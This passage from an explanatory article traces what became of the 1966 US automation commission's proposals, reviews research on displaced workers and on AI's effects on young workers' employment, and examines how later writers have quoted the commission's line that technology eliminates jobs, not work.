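To help declining areas, the commission wanted each regional Federal Reserve bank to lead economic development in its district, with an advisory council, a bank for long-term business finance and a technical institute. Sporn called this analysis superficial and the prescriptions "bromidic". He saw no merit in giving the regional banks this job, and no evidence that technical institutes would do much for depressed areas. He argued that even Appalachia contained very different local economies, and that a misguided plan could worsen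 their distress. The three union members also opposed using the Federal Reserve, but did not join the rest of his criticism.

### What became of the proposals

Public service employment came closest to what the commission had wanted. In 1968, Garth Mangum, the commission's former executive secretary, testified at a U.S. congressional hearing that also received a survey of public service job needs in large cities. Congress funded a modest programme in 1971 and a larger one from 1973, which employed about 750,000 people at its peak in 1978. Congress ended the scheme in 1981.

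President Richard Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children in 1969, but the plan failed in the Senate. Congress later guaranteed an income to elderly, blind and disabled people and created a tax credit for low-paid parents. Neither program gave an income to a displaced worker with no earnings. Displaced workers gained better pension rights in 1974, when Congress set minimum vesting rules and created a pension insurance fund, which the commission had asked the government to study. Since 1989, larger employers have generally had to give 60 days' notice of plant closures.

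The states still run the employment services, and the Federal Reserve never took on the regional role. A national online job bank opened in the 1990s and closed in 2007. Congress did not make general relocation aid permanent. The main federal relocation allowances went to people who had lost their jobs because of imports, so eligibility depended on why a worker had been displaced.

### How well displaced workers recovered

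The best-known test of whether displaced workers recover is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left during the early and middle 1980s. Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs, those who left firms making deep job cuts were still earning about 25 percent less in the sixth year than they probably would have otherwise. Most of the displaced workers had found new jobs long before then.

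The study measured what happened to particular workers, not to total employment. It also did not isolate the effect of technology, since Pennsylvania's factories were suffering from recession and foreign competition as well. Long-serving workers from failing firms probably lose more than most people who change jobs. Still, the losses were much too large and lasting to be a brief adjustment.

Later studies found that displaced workers also had unstable incomes for 15 to 20 years and higher mortality, according to *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026). The paper also cites Jacobson and his co-authors' finding that earnings losses were larger where local employment was growing slowly. That supports the commission's view that strong demand reduces the harm from displacement, though it doesn't show that demand eliminates it.

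James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross isolated the effect of technology much more cleanly in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network, replacing the operators who had connected calls by hand. Cities switched at different times, so the economists could compare places that had just automated with places that had not. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by between half and four-fifths. Later groups of young women were no less likely to have a job, and went into office work and services instead. But ten years after a city switched, the women who had been operators at the time were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work.

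Few historical cases test the commission's claim as directly as this one. The next generation of young women in each city still found work, but much of the harm fell on the women already doing the job.

### When a whole area loses work

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how industrial robots affected employment and wages in 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas had many more jobs than others in industries where robots were spreading. Because local conditions could also lead firms to buy robots, they predicted each area's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and from robot use in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's share of adults in work by about 0.39 percentage points, or 390 people per 100,000 adults, and its wages by about 0.77 percent, compared with other areas.

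These results concern total employment in an area, so they challenge the commission more directly than a study of displaced workers does. They are weaker evidence about the whole country, because comparing places shows how much worse one did than another but misses any benefit they all shared. To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to add a model of trade between areas. The estimated national losses were about half the local ones, at 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42 percent for wages. National unemployment was below 5 percent in 2007, which suggests that managing total demand can keep the national rate low without bringing work back to the places that lost it.

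Trade hit many of the same kinds of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for Chinese imports and still found losses from robots. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared the effects of Chinese imports and computers in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). Areas facing more Chinese competition lost employment overall. Areas with many routine jobs that computers could do lost those jobs, but their total employment did not fall. Part of the reason robots reduced local employment and computers did not may be that robots were concentrated in a few manufacturing industries, while computers spread across most of the economy.

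### AI and young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early signs that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, was displacing workers. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026, and divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Employment in the sample had risen by about 6 percent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement.

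Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The gap is therefore not strictly displacement, because most of the people affected never had the job. The commission had said that newcomers' difficulty in finding a first job depended largely on total demand. But weak demand alone would not obviously explain why young people in exposed occupations were hurt when older colleagues in the same occupations were not. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where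 people used AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists argued that interest rates did not explain the fall in entry-level hiring well, and that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. They did not claim that AI had caused all of it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Their main sample also includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, which tend to grow faster than average, so the 6 percent rise is not an estimate of national employment growth.

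Broader data show less sign of trouble. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, compared unemployment rates up to 2026 across occupations with different exposure to AI. It concluded that the labour market was softening generally, not that AI was destroying jobs. Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. Yale University's Budget Lab had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed remarkably steady, and the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs was not rising.

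These findings can all be true together. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never been hired doesn't count as unemployed from any occupation. Employment can also fall in a small age group without changing the total much. The Yale shares show changes in the mix of jobs but not in the total number, so they would stay the same if employment fell by the same percentage in every group.

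### Who could adapt to losing a job to AI

Manning and Aguirre asked which workers would cope best if AI displaced them. They scored 356 occupations, covering almost the whole US workforce, on workers' savings and age, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, and how many suitable jobs exist where they live. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, were in highly exposed occupations with scores in the bottom quarter.

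Most of this second group do clerical and administrative work, and 86 percent are women, as Manning, Aguirre and colleagues report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026). Many are office clerks, secretaries and receptionists. Their share of employment is highest in smaller cities, especially college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many office staff.

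The scores don't predict how many jobs will disappear or what will happen to total employment. They may also make professionals look safer than they are. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school. Savings can help a lawyer through a long job search, but they don't restore the old salary. The only age-related weakness that the main version of the index counts is a high share of workers over 55, so it would not identify the young people in the Stanford data.

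Manning and colleagues also warn that the index relies mostly on studies of local job losses, in which related occupations elsewhere were still hiring. AI could affect many office occupations at once. A displaced secretary with skills suited to reception or payroll work might then find that employers were cutting those jobs too.

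## How the sentence has been quoted since 1966

On its own, "technology eliminates jobs, not work" can mean three things. It can be a finding about the United States between 1953 and 1965, that machines affected who was unemployed while weak spending explained how many people were. It can be a general law that technology never shrinks the total amount of paid work. Or it can be half of a policy statement, that technology need not shrink paid work as long as the government keeps total demand growing.

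Different evidence would count against each. The finding is about the 1950s, so only better historical evidence could overturn it, and the effects of AI could not. One lasting case of machines reducing total employment would refute the law. The policy statement would be wrong if machines kept large numbers of people out of work while demand was growing strongly, but it could still be right despite very high unemployment if the government had let spending fall short.

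The commission's wording is partly responsible for the confusion. The paragraph begins in the past tense, with the years after the Korean war, but the sentence about jobs and work is in the present tense and names no date or country. A reader who stops there could take it for a general law. Only the next sentence, on the "continuous obligation" of economic policy, makes the claim conditional again.

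Few writers seem to have quoted the sentence in the decades after 1966. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), the debate ended almost instantly, as the Vietnam War pushed unemployment down to 3.4 percent and public attention moved to the war and civil rights. The clearest quotations come from 2014 and 2015, soon after Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University warned that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation.

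### Taylor quotes the whole paragraph

Timothy Taylor, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reprinted the full paragraph in a 2014 post on his blog, Conversable Economist. He guessed that many economists could still accept most of it, though some would now put less weight on stimulating demand and more on supply-side growth and problems of adjustment, and would worry about inequality at least as much as unemployment. His reprint included the lines on policy, so readers could interpret the sentence as part of a policy argument, but he judged it as a historical finding. He wrote that it "proved true for the 1960s" but that people disagreed about whether it would stay true.

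Taylor also said that when he brings up the report with people who fear for jobs, they usually answer that today's technology is totally different. He replies that the real issue is how an economy and its workers get through a transition, and that decades of technological shocks have not produced a steadily rising unemployment rate. He accepts that the next shock could be unlike all the others, but he is wary of anyone who says so.

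The commission's own evidence gives his critics a little more support than he does. The American Interest reports that the commission surveyed the 36 largest American industries and found 16 unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. Part of the commission's confidence therefore came from how slowly automation was spreading in the 1960s, and that confidence may not be justified for a technology that spreads faster.

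### Where Autor stops

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) quotes three consecutive sentences from the paragraph. The first is about how technology affects who is unemployed, the second is about how demand affects how many people are unemployed, and the third is "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work". The quotation ends just before the commission turns to what policy must do.

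He next lists the commission's remedies, such as public jobs and two years of free college, taking the list from a 1966 newspaper report.

The cut does limited damage, because readers still learn from the middle sentence that demand matters most. But the newspaper's list omits taxes and government spending, so readers learn how the commission wanted to help people whom growth might leave behind, but not that its main remedy for unemployment was growth. Autor summarizes the commission as concluding that automation "did not threaten employment". The commission actually concluded that automation need not threaten employment if the government adopted the right policies.

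Autor sees the commission as part of the history of automation scares, and he makes his own case for why work has lasted. He does not treat the sentence as a law. He writes that "no fundamental economic law" guarantees every adult a living, and he agrees that arguments about future machines cannot be settled by looking at the past.

Autor's case is quite different from the commission's. He argues that when machines take over some of the tasks in a process, the remaining tasks usually become more valuable. His best-known example, from research by James Bessen, is the bank teller. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines let banks cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third, but cheaper branches, along with deregulation, helped raise the number of urban branches by more than 40 percent. The number of American tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although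 they became a smaller share of the workforce. Autor warns against treating tellers as typical. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will generally see his wages fall.

Demand matters in Autor's account too, but it comes from households wanting more as they get richer. He calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people would not choose to. By contrast, the economist Robert Heilbroner predicted in the 1960s that there would be a ceiling on how much people wanted to buy. Akst recounts in *Automation Anxiety* (2013) that Herbert Simon replied to Heilbroner that people could think up reasonable ways to spend the money. So far they have, as Simon expected.

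Still, Autor's claim is about "the very long run", and the commission was worried about much shorter periods. It blamed the rising unemployment of the 1950s on about seven years of slow growth in demand. Spending can easily fall behind production for seven years even if it keeps up over a century, and the missing sentence matters during those years.

Later in the essay, Autor discusses models in which a burst of robot productivity enriches one generation of owners and leaves the next generation with less demand for its labour. He writes that the fundamental threat in these models is "misgovernance", not technology, because the right tax on capital would make the advance broadly beneficial. This comes close to the commission's full argument, which also made the benefits of technology depend on policy, but on demand management rather than a tax.

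Autor (2015), in *Paradox of Abundance*, writes that the commission found no threat to employment "at that time" and recommended its remedies as insurance in case one appeared. The better-known essay differs slightly, presenting the remedies as a response to severe disruption. That account is closer to the commission's thinking, since the commission wanted to help displaced workers even if total employment never fell.

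### The sentence as a general law

The science writer Ronald Bailey used the sentence as the subtitle and closing quotation of Reason's *Why Are There Any Jobs Still Left?*, and added: "That is as true today as it was then." He left out the obligation the commission placed on policy. Reason is a libertarian magazine, so it is a slightly odd place to find a quotation from a government commission that wanted continuous management of demand.

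Bailey's main evidence is that the number of employed Americans rose from about 58 million in 1950 to nearly 149 million. He also cites three economists at the consultancy Deloitte, who studied 150 years of British employment and called technological progress a "great job-creating machine". They argue that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things. As an American example, Bailey notes that the share of food budgets spent at restaurants more than doubled from 20 percent in 1960, and that food service jobs grew from 6.4 million to over 15 million.

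The commission would have recognised most of this, but it said that demand, not technology, creates the new jobs, and that policy has to keep demand growing. The employment record cannot show which view is right, because American governments and the Federal Reserve repeatedly tried to revive spending after recessions in the decades Bailey covers. New jobs may have appeared because technology reliably creates them, or because policymakers mostly kept demand growing.

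Bailey also mentions the decline of farm horses and mules as a case of automation that did not stop employment from rising. Leontief had used the same decline as his warning. It supports Leontief if people's work turns out to be more like the horse's than the farmer's, and Bailey otherwise.

On 29 August 2015 the blog Growth Matters used the sentence as the headline of a post, *Technology eliminates jobs, not work*. The post recommended Bailey's article for showing that technology had created far more jobs than it had destroyed.

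### Wrong names and dates

Bailey credited the sentence to "Harold Bowen", but the chairman's name was Howard, and the words were the commission's. The mistake may have started with Autor's citation, "Bowen 1966", a common shorthand for a committee's report that makes a collective text look like one man's book. Bailey may well have found the quotation in Autor's essay, since his article discusses Autor's work and came out within weeks of the essay.

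Taylor once calls the document "the 1964 report", though he gives the correct date, February 1966, elsewhere in the post. The slip is harmless.

A more serious error appears in *Paradox of Abundance*. Autor writes that the commission's conclusions did not entirely calm its critics, and cites an open letter to President Johnson "in 1966" from the "Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Threat". The group was the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, and it sent the letter in 1964, before the commission existed. The wrong date makes the signers appear to be answering the report, but the commission was responding to predictions like theirs when it wrote, "We dissent from this view", as quoted in The American Interest. Autor took his quotation of the letter from Akst, whose *Automation Anxiety* gives the group's correct name.

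Autor's newspaper source is also uncertain, since he cites the *Herald Post* in one essay and the *Herald Press* in the other. The newspaper's phrase "guaranteed minimum income for each family" goes further than the commission did. The commission recommended a floor under family income, but it asked Congress to study the allowance that might provide one.

### What happened to men's work

Economists widely support the sentence as a claim about the past. In a February 2014 poll that Autor describes in *Paradox of Abundance*, 88 percent of leading economists agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43 percent thought that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated, while 28 percent disagreed.

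The economist Arnold Kling, replying to Taylor, thought the fears of the early 1960s had been "fairly well borne out". He reasoned that richer societies take more leisure and that skills adapt slowly. People whose skills keep up with technology enjoy the leisure as shorter hours or earlier retirement, while others get it as unemployment or reluctantly leave the labour force. Kling saw this pattern in the figures for men, and argued that it didn't show in the totals because women were moving from unpaid housework into paid jobs until about 2000.

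Akst's figures fit this. The share of men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, although early retirement explains some of the rise. Autor argues that if men were working less because they could afford to, employment should have fallen most among men with high and rising pay. Instead, between 1979 and 2008 it fell by 7 to 10 percentage points among men aged 25 to 39 with no more than a high school education, and by far more among Black men, while their wages also fell. Autor thought that if weak demand for their skills had driven many of them out of work, this might be "operationally equivalent to technological unemployment".

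This is a good objection to relying on the unemployment rate, which leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. It is a weaker objection to the sentence itself, which is about work in the whole economy, where women's gains count as much as men's losses. Trade may also explain part of what happened to men. Kling's prediction was a harder test, because he expected total employment to follow the male pattern once women's employment had peaked. Bailey's figures show the share of adults in the workforce falling from 65 percent in 2000 to 59 percent by the time he wrote. Kling could read that decline as support for his prediction, while Bailey blamed the recession, retiring baby boomers and longer schooling.

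Akst had been more interested in the people technology hurt than in total employment. He left out the sentence about jobs and work and quoted one from slightly earlier in the same paragraph, where the commission called technological change "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers". Bailey found reassurance in that paragraph, but Akst concluded that the country should share its gains with those workers, through measures such as medical coverage and cheaper higher education.

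### The 1960s scare in the AI debate

Recent writers have used the episode both to demand action on AI and to calm fears about it. An essay written just before President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and excerpted by the history site Bunk, cites the commission's remedies as an example of the bold action AI may require. It says they included a basic income for all families and a guarantee of full employment, but the commission had proposed only an allowance for poorer families and a limited number of public jobs. The essay also says the proposals were ultimately shelved, although Congress later funded public service jobs.

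A January column in The Washington Times (2026) compares the 1964 Triple Revolution letter with what happened later. By the 1980s, it argues, computers had created new industries and employment had grown, because higher productivity lowers costs and leaves consumers with more to spend. The column is right that employment grew, but it omits the high unemployment of the mid-1970s, which cheaper production did not prevent.

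Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in November, sees another period of low unemployment and "spiking fears about automation", and suggests that history may have a lesson for the worriers. The comparison fits 1966 better than the start of the scare. Unemployment was high when TIME published "The Automation Jobless" in February 1961, and people were looking for the cause. The commission could answer them by showing that the cause was weak demand. People who worry about AI while unemployment is low are mostly making a forecast, and a correct diagnosis of the 1950s doesn't show whether that forecast is wrong.
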